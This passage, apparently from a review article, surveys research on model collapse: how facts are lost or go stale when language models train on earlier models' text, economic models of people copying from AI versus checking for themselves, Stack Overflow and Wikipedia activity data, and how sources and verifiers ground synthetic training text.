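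The team also trained the model on passages about world religions and tested it on the same subject. Accuracy fell by 0.05 percentage points per generation, or less than 1 point over 15 generations. With general Wikipedia text, it fell by 0.84 points per generation, or nearly 13 points over the same span. Training on text about the tested subject seems to have slowed the loss of accuracy, though the team tried this with only one subject.

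The missing control is a serious weakness. Repeatedly training a finished model on a small set of passages can damage what it knows even if people wrote every passage, and the experiment can't separate this effect from the effect of synthetic text. The comparison between 25%, 50% and 100% suggests that synthetic text made things worse. But most of the questions were not about the training passages, so the experiment mainly measured how well the model kept facts from its original pretraining, not how well facts passed from one model's text to the next.

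Some of the reported results also conflict. The appendix gives an average accuracy of 72% for short-answer prompts, but the chart of the same test goes no higher than 35%. In the Cortés example, the untrained starting model should be identical in all three conditions, yet it is shown as right in two and wrong in the third. The general pattern may hold, but the exact figures need to be replicated.

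Bhandari and Lingthep included the control that Keisha and colleagues lacked. They trained their first model on human answers. In the recursive condition, they trained each later model on the previous model's answers. In the control condition, they trained each later model on the human answers again. They ran both conditions twice with different random seeds and tested every model on the same 1,000 expert-labelled questions.

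The researchers used a separate program to find the names of diseases and chemicals in each answer, then compared them with the names in the reference answer. The F1 score for this comparison runs from 0 to 1 and falls if an answer omits a name or adds an extra one. They also measured what share of the names appeared in the source passage.

| Change from first to last model | Recursive, 0.5 billion | Control, 0.5 billion | Recursive, 3 billion | Control, 3 billion |
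|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease names (F1) | −0.101 | −0.009 | −0.134 | +0.010 |
| Chemical names (F1) | −0.086 | +0.034 | −0.098 | +0.033 |
| Share of names found in the source | −0.165 | +0.054 | −0.241 | +0.086 |

For each model size, the change went in the same direction in both runs. As the larger model's answers drifted away from the source in the recursive condition, they also grew from 42 to 60 words, while those in the control condition shrank from 43 to 38. The larger model declined more, but two sizes with two runs each provide little evidence about much larger models.

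This loop was not completely closed, because every model was given the original source passages. However, the models used those passages less faithfully after training on earlier models' answers. Random word choice cannot explain the decline, because the program always chose the most likely next word allowed by fixed rules against repetition. Those rules may have contributed, since a ban on repeating any run of three tokens can force a model to rephrase a long disease name.

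The main uncertainty is whether the answers became less factually accurate. The measures deduct points from a correct answer if it uses a synonym for a disease, but not from an answer that names the right disease and reverses the finding. Bhandari and Lingthep acknowledge that their measures don't establish medical error and recommend that experts judge the answers directly.

Shabgahi and colleagues designed their loop to be closer to how a corpus grows. At each stage, the latest model rewrote all the earlier text, and the researchers added a new batch of human text the same size as the first. The share of human text fell from 100% at the first stage to 50%, 33% and eventually about a sixth. Unlike in the accumulation experiments, the rewritten text replaced the originals, so the oldest batch survived only in a version that had been rewritten repeatedly.

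They measured recall by giving the model a context from the training text with two continuations, one true and one false, and checking which one the model gave a higher probability. Guessing would score 50%. With ordinary training on Wikipedia, recall across all the batches rose from 64.0% after the first stage to 69.2% after the last for Llama, and from 67.7% to 68.1% for Gemma, so neither model lost facts, judged by these totals.

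An average over all facts can hide the loss of those that have passed through the loop most often. Between the first and second regeneration, Llama's score on the first batch of facts dropped below 75%, which is halfway between guessing and a perfect score. The total probably rose because each stage added human text with new facts, which outweighed the losses from the old text. Meanwhile, Llama's scores fell from 58.5% to 45.7% on a test of everyday reasoning and from 75.1% to 63.3% on a test of grammar.

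The team proposes ignoring, during training, any token to which the model already gives a probability above a threshold, such as 90%. Models are more confident about text they wrote themselves, so this reduces that text's influence. With this change, Llama's total recall reached 71.4%, and its score on the first batch stayed above 75% for longer. The paper gives the increase as 2.3 times as long in one place and 1.7 times in another. The recall test uses a single false alternative, like Krestnikov's pairwise score, so it may overstate what the models know.

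### One outside example per round

Jangjoo and colleagues proved that, for models much simpler than language models, adding a single example from outside the model each time it is retrained can be enough to prevent collapse. This holds even if the amount of the model's own output in the training data grows without limit.

In ordinary statistics, one example among millions has almost no effect. A single outside example matters when a model is trained repeatedly on its own output, because that output shifts the model at random, while the outside example shifts it in the same direction, on average, in every round. If the model generates more data, both effects become weaker in each round, and the balance between them stays the same.

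After many rounds, the probability of finding the model with parameters θ settles into

P(θ) ∝ p₀(θ)<sup>2u</sup> × e<sup>−2m D(q‖θ)</sup>

Here q is the outside source, D(q‖θ) measures how far the model is from that source, and m is the number of outside examples per round. p₀ describes any preference built into the training method, and u is 1 if there is such a preference and 0 otherwise. The formula doesn't include the amount of self-generated data. The researchers checked the formula in simulations of up to ten million rounds. In one of these, the model described ten on-off switches and trained each round on 50 of its own examples and one from outside.

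The formula also shows that avoiding collapse does not guarantee accuracy. With no outside examples, m is zero and the result depends only on the built-in preference. In some models this preference alone prevents collapse, so the model keeps producing varied output indefinitely, but that output no longer depends on the facts. Guo and colleagues cite a similar result from the theory of repeated learning, a proof that a chain of idealised learners, each taught by the one before, ends up reflecting the learners' initial assumptions whatever the first one saw.

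Outside examples can bring back lost facts, but one per round is too few to keep many of them. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common facts, and a table trains in each round on 1,000 of its own statements and one from outside. A given fact arrives from outside once every 1,000 rounds on average, and a single new copy has an 84% chance of disappearing within ten rounds. Population geneticists use the same mathematics for a small population with occasional migrants, and their formulas imply that the table would contain only about 13 of the 1,000 facts at any one time, or roughly 75 with ten outside statements per round.

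This table has avoided collapse because it never settles permanently on one statement, but it has lost almost everything it once contained. A lineage can retain thousands of unrelated facts only if it has either the original record of each one or outside text that mentions each one often enough to replace lost copies.

Jangjoo and colleagues warn that the exact result may not carry over to large neural networks, which have far more parameters than classical statistics assumes. They also found that the details matter even in simple models. In one example, a small amount of outside data prevented collapse but a built-in preference did not.

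### From small loops to real training

The experiments on facts all used models with at most 3 billion parameters, and most used very little text. Keisha and colleagues used 8,000 passages, or about half a million tokens, which is less than a ten-millionth of the text used in the largest Olmo 3 pretraining run.

A fact that makes up 1 in 1,000 statements is less likely to be lost when the corpus is larger. But a fact expected to appear only once has about a 37% chance of being missing from the next corpus, whether the corpus has a thousand statements or a trillion. With more text, the facts at risk are rarer, and many of them are the singletons that also cause errors in models trained only on true statements.

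The experiments also differ from ordinary development because they adjust a model that has already finished pretraining, so some of the decline may come from overwriting old knowledge. Pretraining a new model from scratch avoids this problem, but the new model also can't draw on knowledge that an earlier one stored. In *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs*, Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues came somewhat closer to real practice by continuing the pretraining of existing models. They found that accuracy consistently dropped when the share of synthetic text was high, and that realistic selection of that text only partly reduced the drop.

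Selection had mixed results for computer code as well. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) trained four families of code models on their own output for five rounds, and every one ended below its starting score on two programming tests. Reviewing the code before training changed how far the scores fell, but none of the review methods reliably prevented a decline. (How well other kinds of verifier work depends on what they check.)

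Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SIGMA* that most research studies a single model learning from itself, or a fixed teacher and student, whereas the web contains text from many models, some of which also search for sources. Pooling text from these models would help only to the extent that their errors are independent, and models trained on much the same pages may share omissions and misconceptions.

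The fully closed loop, in which each model trains only on the answers of earlier models, is the least realistic part of these experiments. Developers can keep old human text about subjects such as Shakespeare or the moon landing, however much models write about them. For facts already in that text, experiments that add model answers to the original data are more relevant than experiments that replace the data with those answers. Keeping old text doesn't help with newer facts, such as the closure of a bridge this morning.

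## Facts that change, and the people who report them

A sentence can become false without anyone altering it. If a town's web page correctly reported last month that the bridge was open, and the council has since closed it, even an exact copy of the page is now wrong. A model trained on that page gives a *stale answer*, one that was once true but no longer is. Keeping old text in the corpus preserves both the facts that stay the same and the sentences that have gone out of date. Correcting those sentences takes new data, so a model's accuracy depends on who produces that data and whether they will keep doing so once they can ask a model instead.

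### Rogers' paradox

In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers studied a similar problem by modelling a population in a changing environment. Each person could either work out the best way to behave, which took effort, or copy someone from the previous generation, which was easier, but the copied behaviour might be out of date. In the model, copying made no difference to how well the population did in the long run. This result is known as *Rogers' paradox* because copying saves effort and so would be expected to help.

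Suppose each driver gains 1 from knowing whether the bridge is open and loses 0.3 by walking down to look, so a driver who looks gains 0.7 overall. While nearly everyone looks, a driver who copies a neighbour is almost always right and avoids the walk, so more drivers start to copy. Soon many of them are copying people who also copied, and their news is older. Copying spreads until a copied answer is right only 70% of the time, when copying is no better than looking. Every driver then gains 0.7 on average, the same as if nobody had been able to copy.

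*Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) simulates 1,000 people in a world where the best behaviour has a 1% chance of changing at each step. When people can learn only individually, about 58% of the population is well adapted in the long run. That figure stays the same when people can also copy each other, and when the researchers then add an AI system that anyone can consult for free and that matches the population's average knowledge at every step.

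### How much a lineage still gets right

Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, a preprint by a single author, applies this theory to lineages of language models. Three probabilities determine whether the next model in a lineage holds a given fact:

- φ is the probability that the fresh data in its corpus supply the fact.
- σ is the probability that the synthetic text passes on a fact that the previous model held.
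- u is the probability that the fact changes between one generation and the next.

The next model holds the fact if the fresh data supply it. Otherwise, the previous model must have held it, the synthetic text must have passed it on, and it must still be true. If q<sub>t</sub> is the share of facts that generation t holds, then

q<sub>t+1</sub> = φ + (1 − φ)σ(1 − u)q<sub>t</sub>

After enough generations the share stops changing, at

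q* = φ / (1 − (1 − φ)σ(1 − u))

With φ = 0.3 and σ = 0.8, q* is 0.3/0.44, or 0.68, if no facts change. If a tenth of facts change in each generation, q* is 0.3/0.496, or 0.60. Perfect copying (σ = 1) would preserve every fact if none changed, but only 81% of them if a tenth changed in each generation. With no fresh data (φ = 0), q* is zero unless copying is perfect and facts never change.

A second equation gives the share of facts for which the lineage holds an outdated value. In the example with σ = 0.8 and a tenth of facts changing, this share settles at about 8%. Adding it to the 60% that are still true gives 68%, the same total as in the unchanging world. The model has as many answers as before, but some of the true ones have become false. (This equation is an approximation that ignores facts that change back.)

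φ is not the same as the share of fresh text in the corpus. In Le's tests on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, when fresh text made up 10% of a corpus, that text alone contained 15% as many different rare words as the first, wholly human corpus. When it made up 30%, it contained 40% as many. Doubling the fresh text doesn't double what it supplies, because much of the addition repeats words already there. An earlier version of the preprint treated the two quantities as equal and still fitted the final results well, but only because two errors cancelled out. Le credits a reviewer with pointing out the problem.

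### Two thousand people who keep moving house

To test the equation, Le invented 2,000 people with random names and assigned each to one of 50 cities. The human text in each generation stated where people currently lived, using 16 sentence patterns such as "X lives in Y". It mentioned some people hundreds of times and half of the 2,000 only about once. Between generations, each person moved to a different city with a fixed probability.

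Le used OPT-125m, a small open model with 125 million parameters. Each generation trained on 4,000 passages of 64 tokens, a mixture of fresh text and text from the previous model. In "restart" lineages, every generation started from the original pretrained parameters, while in "inherit" lineages it started from the previous generation's parameters. Le ran 105 lineages of ten generations each, three for every combination of settings. The table shows the results with 30% fresh text, averaged over generations 6 to 10. Stale answers are given as a share of all answers.

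| People who move, per generation | Restart: accuracy | Restart: stale | Inherit: accuracy | Inherit: stale | All fresh text: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 0% | 65% | 0% | 55% |
| 5% | 20% | 2% | 55% | 5% | 53% |
| 10% | 18% | 3% | 50% | 8% | 53% |
| 20% | 15% | 5% | 40% | 14% | 52% |
| 40% | 12% | 8% | 28% | 21% | 53% |

When nobody moved, replacing 70% of the fresh text with model output cut accuracy from 55% to 19% in the restart lineages. Earlier experiments on repeated training showed the same kind of loss. Inheriting parameters more than offset this loss, because each model added facts from its training text to those it already stored.

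That advantage shrank as people moved more often. With 40% moving per generation, the inherit lineages gave the correct city for only 28% of people and an outdated one for 21%. They still beat the restart lineages at every rate of change, but lineages trained entirely on fresh text did better than both when at least 10% of people moved per generation.

Some of the stale answers are probably random guesses that happened to name a former home. In the fastest-changing world, a typical person had lived in about three other cities by the later generations, so a model that picked a wrong city at random would name a former home about 6% of the time. On that estimate, guessing could explain five or six of the eight percentage points in the restart lineages, but less than five of the 21 in the inherit lineages. It could also explain the stale answers in lineages that saw only fresh text, which were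 at most 3%. The evidence that models pass on outdated facts is therefore much stronger where they inherit parameters.

Le also tested the equation on results it had not been fitted to. He estimated φ and σ from restart lineages in the unchanging world, then predicted accuracy at each rate of change. For people whom the text mentioned a few times per generation, the predictions were off by 2.3 percentage points on average. The equation did not work for the people mentioned most often, because accuracy on their facts hardly declined in the unchanging world, so Le could not separate φ from σ. It also described the inherit lineages poorly, because there fresh text overwrites old values inside the model instead of competing with copied text.

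New subject matter did much less damage than changed facts. In another test, Le trained lineages on abstracts of language-technology papers from 2023 to 2026, all written after OPT's pretraining. Some lineages saw abstracts from one period throughout, and others switched to a later batch at every generation. Switching made little difference to how well the models predicted current text. A sentence about someone's address becomes false when they move, but old sentences about other topics stay true when a new topic appears.

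In the invented world, every fact is of one type and changes at the same rate, and nothing in the example sentences shows when they were written. Many real pages carry dates, which might help a model prefer the latest value. Real facts also change at very different rates, from the price of a share to the height of a mountain, so no single u describes a whole corpus.

### Filters that keep plausible text

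Developers rarely train on everything a model writes, and they often keep only the text that looks most natural. Le compares this to *conformist* learning, in which people copy whatever is most common around them. In theory, conformists lose rare knowledge faster than people who copy at random.

In one test, OPT-125m wrote 8,000 passages per generation, and Le kept the half to which the model gave the highest probability. After ten generations, the corpus had 5% of the rare words it started with, compared with 57% when he kept a random half. The model's own writing also became repetitive, with 267 distinct three-word sequences per 1,000 words instead of 940.

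Results were more mixed for a much simpler program, which predicts each word from the two before it. Filtering by the program's own probabilities made little difference. When the filter used scores from a separate reference model, the corpus lost nearly all its rare words within twelve generations, while unfiltered text kept about a fifth of them. A filter that favoured rare words preserved more of them, but made the program worse at predicting human text because it also kept the errors around those words.

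These tests used books and Wikipedia text and counted words, so they don't directly measure how filters affect facts or stale answers. But there is little reason to expect plausibility to help with stale answers. "The bridge is open" sounds just as natural after the bridge closes as before, so a verifier needs information about the bridge to reject it.

### When people can ask the model instead

Le models the people who write fresh training data, whereas most research on model collapse treats that data as available in any amount. There are many facts, each of which changes with probability u between one language model release and the next, and a right answer is worth 1. Some people find out for themselves at a cost c and are always right. Others ask the current language model at almost no cost and are right with probability a. Both groups publish what they believe, and the next language model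 trains on their text and some text that the language model writes directly. Over time, people switch to whichever method has the higher payoff.

Someone who finds out earns 1 − c, and someone who asks earns a. If asking pays better, more people ask, the corpus fills with copies, and the next model is less accurate. If finding out pays better, the reverse happens. The two methods can coexist only when

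a = 1 − c

If finding out costs 0.3, the model's accuracy therefore settles at 70%, regardless of its size or how much text it trains on. People gain at first, while most still find out for themselves and the model is accurate, but they end up no better off than before the model existed.

Someone still has to supply fresh reports to hold accuracy at that level. When copying is perfect, the share of the corpus that must be fresh is

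f = u(1 − c) / (c(1 − u))

With c at 0.3 and 5% of facts changing per release, this is about 12%. If models write 30% of the corpus directly, about 18% of people must keep finding out for themselves, rising to about 31% if models write 60%. If models write more than about 88%, the corpus has too little room for the fresh reports that make the model worth asking. Imperfect copying raises the requirement. With σ at 0.8, about 32% of the corpus must be fresh even if no fact ever changes.

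The strict paradox holds only if finding out takes everyone the same effort. When Le let that effort vary evenly across people from 0 to 0.6, with models writing 30% of the corpus, accuracy settled at 81% and the average payoff rose from 0.70 to 0.84. The gains went to people who would have found it hard to find out for themselves. This seems realistic, since a town's residents can easily look at a bridge and a driver 200 miles away can't. Accuracy still depended on the people who found the two options equally attractive, and it fell to 76% when models wrote 60% of the corpus.

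The model in this calculation also states each value as often as its corpus does. A model that always gives the most common value keeps giving outdated values for longer, because its answer changes only when the new value outnumbers the old one. In a simulation with nine statements per fact, this raised the fresh share needed from 12% to 32%. Following the majority can remove independent mistakes, as with the five reports about the bridge, but it also discards the reports of the few people who first notice a change.

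### Cheap checking as a way out

In a further version of the model, people can ask first, test the answer, and find the right one themselves only if it is wrong. Testing an answer often takes less effort than starting from nothing. For example, a programmer might need a minute to run a command suggested by a chatbot, but an hour to work out the command from the manual.

If a check costs v, a person who checks earns

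1 − v − (1 − a)c

because they always pay for the check and pay c only when the answer turns out to be wrong. With v at 0.05, c at 0.3 and the model at 70% accuracy, a checker earns 0.86, well above the 0.70 that everyone else gets. People therefore take up checking, and because what they publish is correct, the next model improves. The process levels off at an accuracy of 1 − v/(1 − c), which here is about 93%. At that point some people still ask without checking, because the model is right so often that checking no longer pays better.

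The average payoff also rises to about 0.93, and the outcome is stable. If too many people stop checking, the model gets worse and checking becomes worthwhile again. This works only when v is less than c(1 − c), which is 0.21 in the example. Le concludes that tools that help users check answers against sources would benefit later models as well as users. He confirmed the calculations by simulating the same model, but has not tested this part with trained models or real users. The benefit depends heavily on what people check against, because a web page that copied its answer from the model would always seem to confirm that answer.

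Collins and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in their simulations. When the AI was withdrawn whenever people would do better by learning for themselves, they relied on it less, but the population's long-run knowledge didn't change. Letting people see the AI's answer first, then learn for themselves when it failed, raised long-run knowledge, though by less when the world changed very quickly. They assume that people can tell when an answer has failed, which is easier with a computer command than with a date in a biography.

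They also let the AI learn directly from the world, as a system does when it runs code and reads the error messages. This improved the population's knowledge if such learning took little effort and usually succeeded. An AI that learned often but badly reduced that knowledge, especially when people didn't check its answers. In *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* (2025), simulated learners who could learn from several AI systems and people escaped the paradox when they were matched to suitable sources.

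Reliance on a model may also weaken people's ability to find things out. Collins and colleagues modeled a population in which each use of the AI cut a person's chance of learning successfully by a tenth, so ten uses left them with about 35% of their original ability. The population ended up worse off than when people relied only on checking. It did better when people could also learn from each other, which took more effort than using the AI but did not reduce their skill.

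### From no better off to worse off

Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion. In their model, two people work on a joint product and share its benefit equally. Each can do their part, do nothing, or delegate their part to an AI, which takes less effort than doing it themselves. The AI's work is as good as a person's at first, but gets worse as more people use the AI.

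Suppose two people make a joint product that is worth 4.5 to each of them, and doing one's part costs 2. Both do the work, and each ends up with 2.5. An AI then becomes available at a cost of 1.5. With the rate of decline the researchers use to illustrate severe collapse, the population settles with half the people using the AI, and everyone ends up with 2.25.

People who still do the work themselves are worse off, because they put in as much effort as before while some of their partners now contribute worse work. If some people use the AI while others don't, both groups must be equally well off, so everyone is worse off. Baumann and colleagues prove that this happens whenever people would have done the task without AI and collapse is severe enough to keep some of them doing it themselves. Le's result is milder because someone who walks down to the bridge learns the same thing whatever other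 people do.

Introducing AI helps with tasks that nobody would otherwise have done, such as transcribing routine meetings, even if the AI gets worse with use. It can also help when it replaces human work entirely, provided the effort saved outweighs the loss of quality. But people who get used to AI on routine tasks may start using it where it does harm, and losses are larger in a version of the model that includes such habits.

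These conclusions depend on the assumption that use makes the AI worse. Experiments where developers keep their original data suggest that this need not happen for old facts. The assumption is more reasonable for facts that change, because old text can't replace missing reports of new events. But the model measures the quality of work in general, not accuracy, and includes no option to check an answer first.

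### Stack Overflow after ChatGPT

The clearest field evidence on whether people publish less once they can ask a model comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask and answer questions in public. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026), quoting the site's public database, reports that the number of new questions per year has fallen as follows.

| Period | New questions |
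|---|---|
| 2016 (the highest year) | 2,183,926 |
| 2022 (ChatGPT appeared in late November) | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 |

The site received 1,442 questions in July 2026, 99.3% fewer than in its busiest month, March 2014. The database omits deleted questions, and older questions have had more time to be deleted, so the actual drop is probably slightly larger.

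Chatbots don't explain all of Stack Overflow's decline. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* dates its start to around 2014, and many users had long complained of hostile moderation. But the site still received over 1.3 million questions in 2022, before the steep fall. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) compared Stack Overflow with its Russian- and Chinese-language counterparts and with mathematics sites, where ChatGPT was less available or less useful, and attributes a 15.6% fall in posts to ChatGPT in the early months after its release. *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) reports that answers, which contain most of the information later models could use, fell by 22%, though it simply compares the periods before and after ChatGPT's release.

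Fewer questions doesn't necessarily mean less new knowledge, because many questions repeat old ones. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, studied more than two million questions posted between 2020 and 2025. The share of Python questions that were basic fell from about a third to about 7%, while the advanced share rose from 15% to 54%. Subjects with little previous coverage also gained share, including OpenAI's programming interface, whose share rose almost nineteenfold.

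Han and colleagues conclude that complex, less common knowledge persists, but their figures are shares of a rapidly shrinking number of questions. If the Python shares held for the whole site, the number of advanced questions would have fallen from about 200,000 in 2022 to fewer than 60,000 in 2025. Advanced questions are the most likely to record something new, such as a bug in the latest version of a program.

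Other sites have not followed the same course. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) estimates that posts in communities where people ask for information rose by 5.1% relative to comparison communities. The rise could be due to chance, but the data rule out a fall of more than 3.4%. The estimate covers only the period around ChatGPT's launch, and posting in these communities changed more later. Programming may be unusual because chatbots answer coding questions well and users can test the answers immediately.

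### Wikipedia's readers and editors

The evidence from Wikipedia is much less clear, and it is stronger for a decline in reading than in writing. *Wikipedia at 25* (Seets, Lieb and Smith, 2026) cites a report by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, that human page views in 2025 were about 8% lower than in the same months of 2024. The Foundation found this after improving its detection of bots that had passed as human readers, according to Search Engine Journal's *Wikipedia Traffic Down As AI Answers Rise*. The Foundation blamed both social platforms and AI search. By May 2026 it was aiming to keep the fall in views from Google below 10% by the end of December, according to The Signpost (2026), a newspaper written by Wikipedia volunteers.

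The Wikimedia Foundation worries that fewer visitors will mean fewer volunteers, as 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* reports. But recruitment was falling well before chatbots. An opinion piece in The Signpost (2026) reports that new registrations fell 36%, from 317,000 a month in 2016 to 202,000 in 2025. It attributes the decline to a generational move away from reading articles, and argues that AI sped up the decline but did not start it.

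The same piece reports that edits rose by 37%. People aren't necessarily reporting more facts, because approved bots make nearly 40% of edits, many of them to fix links or undo vandalism. *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (2024) compared twelve language editions, half of them in languages spoken mainly where ChatGPT was available. It found no evidence of an effect on edits or the number of editors, although views may have grown less where people could use ChatGPT.

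*Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025) compared articles by how similar they were to what ChatGPT would write. The most similar articles lost views relative to the rest. They may also have received fewer edits, especially if they were new, but the evidence was inconclusive. Editors may react more slowly than readers, so studies from the first two years after ChatGPT's release could have missed a later decline in edits.

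### What people publish after asking a model

In Le's model, people who ask a chatbot go on to publish what it told them, and some people probably do this. *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (2026) counted how often answers on the network of sites that includes Stack Overflow used words that language models favour. Use of these words rose more on sites with more computer code, partly among 9,573 authors who posted regularly both before and after ChatGPT's release. The increase among these authors was statistically significant on only one of the measures, and people can pick up a model's vocabulary without copying its answers.

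Stack Overflow's figures suggest that many others publish nothing. This leaves more facts without a fresh report, though it doesn't fill the corpus with copies. In one of Le's simulations, each person writes about one fact at random. If there are as many people as facts, about 63% of the facts get at least one human report per generation. A tenth as many people would cover only about 10%.

A programmer who pastes a new error message into a chatbot still reports a fact, but only to the company that runs the chatbot. Competitors and the public never see the report, and it reaches a later model only if the company includes it in the training data.

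## Machine-written text that is tied to sources or checked

When new human text runs short, developers can have models write more. How closely this text follows the facts depends on what sources the model was given and whether its drafts were then checked.

### Five routes back to the facts

Synthetic text is grounded if some step in producing it depends on the facts. Someone may supply a source before the model writes, or a verifier may reject false drafts afterward.

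| Route | Link to the facts | How the link breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting a source document | The document, if its writer responded to the facts | The document is wrong or out of date, or the model misreads it or adds to it |
| Writing from retrieved pages | Whatever the search returns | The pages copy one another, or don't support what the model writes |
| Running code | What the program does on the inputs tried | The tests miss a case, or the software changes later |
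| Checking a proof | The rules of logic, applied to each step | The formal statement differs from the claim made in words |
| Recording an experiment | An instrument's response to the thing measured | The instrument is faulty, or the model leaves out failed runs |

Text produced by the first two routes can contain both errors from the source and errors made in rewriting it. If 95% of the statements in a set of documents are true and a model copies 97% of them correctly, about 92% of the rewritten statements are true. The copying rate can fall from one generation of models to the next, as it seemed to when Bhandari and Lingthep's models drifted away from the medical passages they were given. Comparing the new text with its source catches copying errors but not errors in the source itself, so Slocum and colleagues' false baking documents would have passed this check.

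Running code and recording an experiment can produce new data. For example, a model can write "this command deletes the folder", run the command on a test machine and record the result. This adds an observation, even if the software came out after the model's training text ended. A proof checker makes no observations, so it can't show whether a bridge is open.

Looking up a title in a catalogue is usually enough to expose an invented reference, but people don't always check, and such references still reach print. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes an audit by Maxim Topaz and colleagues of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. About one in 277 papers published in the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that didn't exist, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023. The sharpest rise coincided with the spread of AI writing tools, though the timing alone doesn't prove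 that models invented the references.

### Rewriting documents so that a model remembers them

A model often fails to store a fact that it has read only once. Rewriting a document many times gives the model more chances to learn the same facts. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024) tested one such method, EntiGraph, on QuALITY, a collection of articles with reading-comprehension questions. EntiGraph has a model list the people, places and ideas in an article, then write new passages about how they relate to one another.

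According to *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which reports the same experiment, GPT-4 turned 1.3 million tokens of articles into 455 million tokens of new text. The researchers then continued pretraining Llama 3 8B on two passes through this text, along with some ordinary pretraining text.

Llama's closed-book accuracy on the questions rose from 39.49% to 56.22%. Each question had four possible answers, so guessing would score 25%. If Llama guessed blindly whenever it didn't know the answer, the share of answers it knew rose from about 19% to about 42%.

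Each doubling of the synthetic text added roughly the same number of points, even though the articles stayed the same. More rewriting added nothing new about their content, so the continued gain probably came from better recall. Some of the facts may have been new to Llama, and the articles supplied those. In information theory terms, rewriting brought the model closer to the limit set by the articles but didn't raise that limit.

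Variety seemed to matter as well as quantity. When the researchers simply rephrased the articles, as Maini and colleagues had done with web pages in 2024, accuracy grew much more slowly as the amount of text increased. Training repeatedly on the original articles was not a good substitute either, perhaps because repeating a small, narrow set of texts so many times harms a model's general command of English. Turning any web page into questions and answers may likewise help a model remember what the page says, but it can't supply a date that the page omits.

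However, the writing model might supply the date from its own memory. GPT-4 was much more capable than Llama 3 8B, so part of the gain may have come from GPT-4's knowledge instead of the articles. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) lists a writer much stronger than the learner among the common situations in which synthetic data helps. The gap in capability also makes EntiGraph hard to compare with experiments on lineages, where each model usually learned from one of its own size.

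Two controls would help to separate these explanations. GPT-4 could write about the same topics without seeing the articles, and Llama could write its own training text from the articles. If GPT-4's text produced little improvement and Llama's produced most of the original improvement, that improvement would have come mainly from the articles. Neither control would show that the articles were true. The questions test agreement with the articles, so a model that learned an article's mistake would still be marked correct.

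### What a verifier adds

Developers can also let a model write freely and select from its drafts. Suppose it writes 1,000 statements about bridges, of which 600 are true. A verifier accepts 90% of the true statements and 20% of the false ones, so it keeps 540 true statements and 80 false ones. The share that is true rises from 60% to

540 / (540 + 80) = 87%

If the verifier accepted true and false statements at the same rate, the share of true statements would stay at 60%, however strict it was. If it rejected 90% of 1,000 statements, for example, it would keep 60 true ones and 40 false ones. Filters that keep plausible text have this weakness when false statements sound as natural as true ones.

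The general rule is simplest in terms of odds, the number of true statements for each false one. If φ is the verifier's acceptance rate for true statements and ψ its rate for false ones, then

odds after checking = odds before checking × φ/ψ

Here φ/ψ is 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, so the odds rise from 1.5 to 6.75. The same verifier gives very different results depending on how good the drafts were.

| True before checking | True after one check | True after a second, independent check |
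|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33% | 69% |
| 60% | 87% | 97% |
| 90% | 98% | 99.5% |

The figures in the last column apply only if the second verifier's mistakes are independent of the first's. If both accept exactly the same false statements, the second check removes none of them.

The verifier in the example also rejected 60 true statements. If these were a random tenth of the true statements, other statements about the same bridges would probably survive. But if they were all about obscure bridges, a model later trained on the selected text would lack knowledge of those bridges, even though the text was more accurate overall.

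Filtering text against a reliable source can make it accurate even when the writer knows nothing about the subject. Suppose a model guesses strangers' birthdays at random, and a clerk with the civil register deletes every wrong guess. About one guess in 365 remains, and all the remaining guesses are correct. All the information about the birthdays came from the register, through the clerk's choice of which guesses to keep.

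### Right answers that a model could not pick out

Feng and colleagues tested selection on a problem whose correct answer a computer can calculate. They trained a small model on 200,000 examples to calculate the eigenvalues of a matrix, which describe how the matrix stretches space. The model's top answer was within 1% of the truth in 20.2% of cases. When it produced 50 candidate answers, at least one was that close in 60.4% of cases. But selecting among the 50 by the model's own probabilities gave an answer that close in only 19.2% of cases.

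New models were then trained on the first model's answers. When the answers were unfiltered, a new model was less accurate than the first, even with 10 million training examples, 50 times as many as the first had. When a verifier kept only answers within 1% of the true eigenvalues, accuracy nearly doubled.

The researchers also weakened the verifier by letting a fixed share of the wrong answers through. Their figures imply that, with 10 million examples, the new model overtook the first once the verifier rejected a little under half of the wrong answers. So an imperfect verifier was enough, as long as it treated right and wrong answers differently.

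They also proved a more striking result for a simplified problem, in which a model sorts items into two classes and the supply of synthetic examples is unlimited. If p is the share of examples with the wrong label before selection, the outcome depends on whether p is above or below

p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

For the verifier in the bridge example, p* is 0.82. The final model is perfect if fewer than 82% of the labels are wrong, but learns the exact opposite of the truth if more than 82% are wrong.

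The threshold is the point at which half of the selected labels are right. A model trained on these labels follows the majority, whether it is right or wrong, because a single rule covers all the examples. When most labels are right, the correct labels on similar examples outweigh a wrong one. No such rule links people's birthdays, so a model that learned each birthday from one selected statement would have no majority to follow and would repeat any errors the verifier had let through.

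In another experiment, Feng and colleagues trained Llama-2 7B on one-eighth of a collection of 307,000 news articles with professional summaries, then had it summarise all of the articles. They scored each new summary by how many words it shared with the professional one. A model trained on the best-scoring eighth of the new summaries did better than one trained on all the professional summaries. Because the scoring used the professional summaries, the selected data included information from what people had written.

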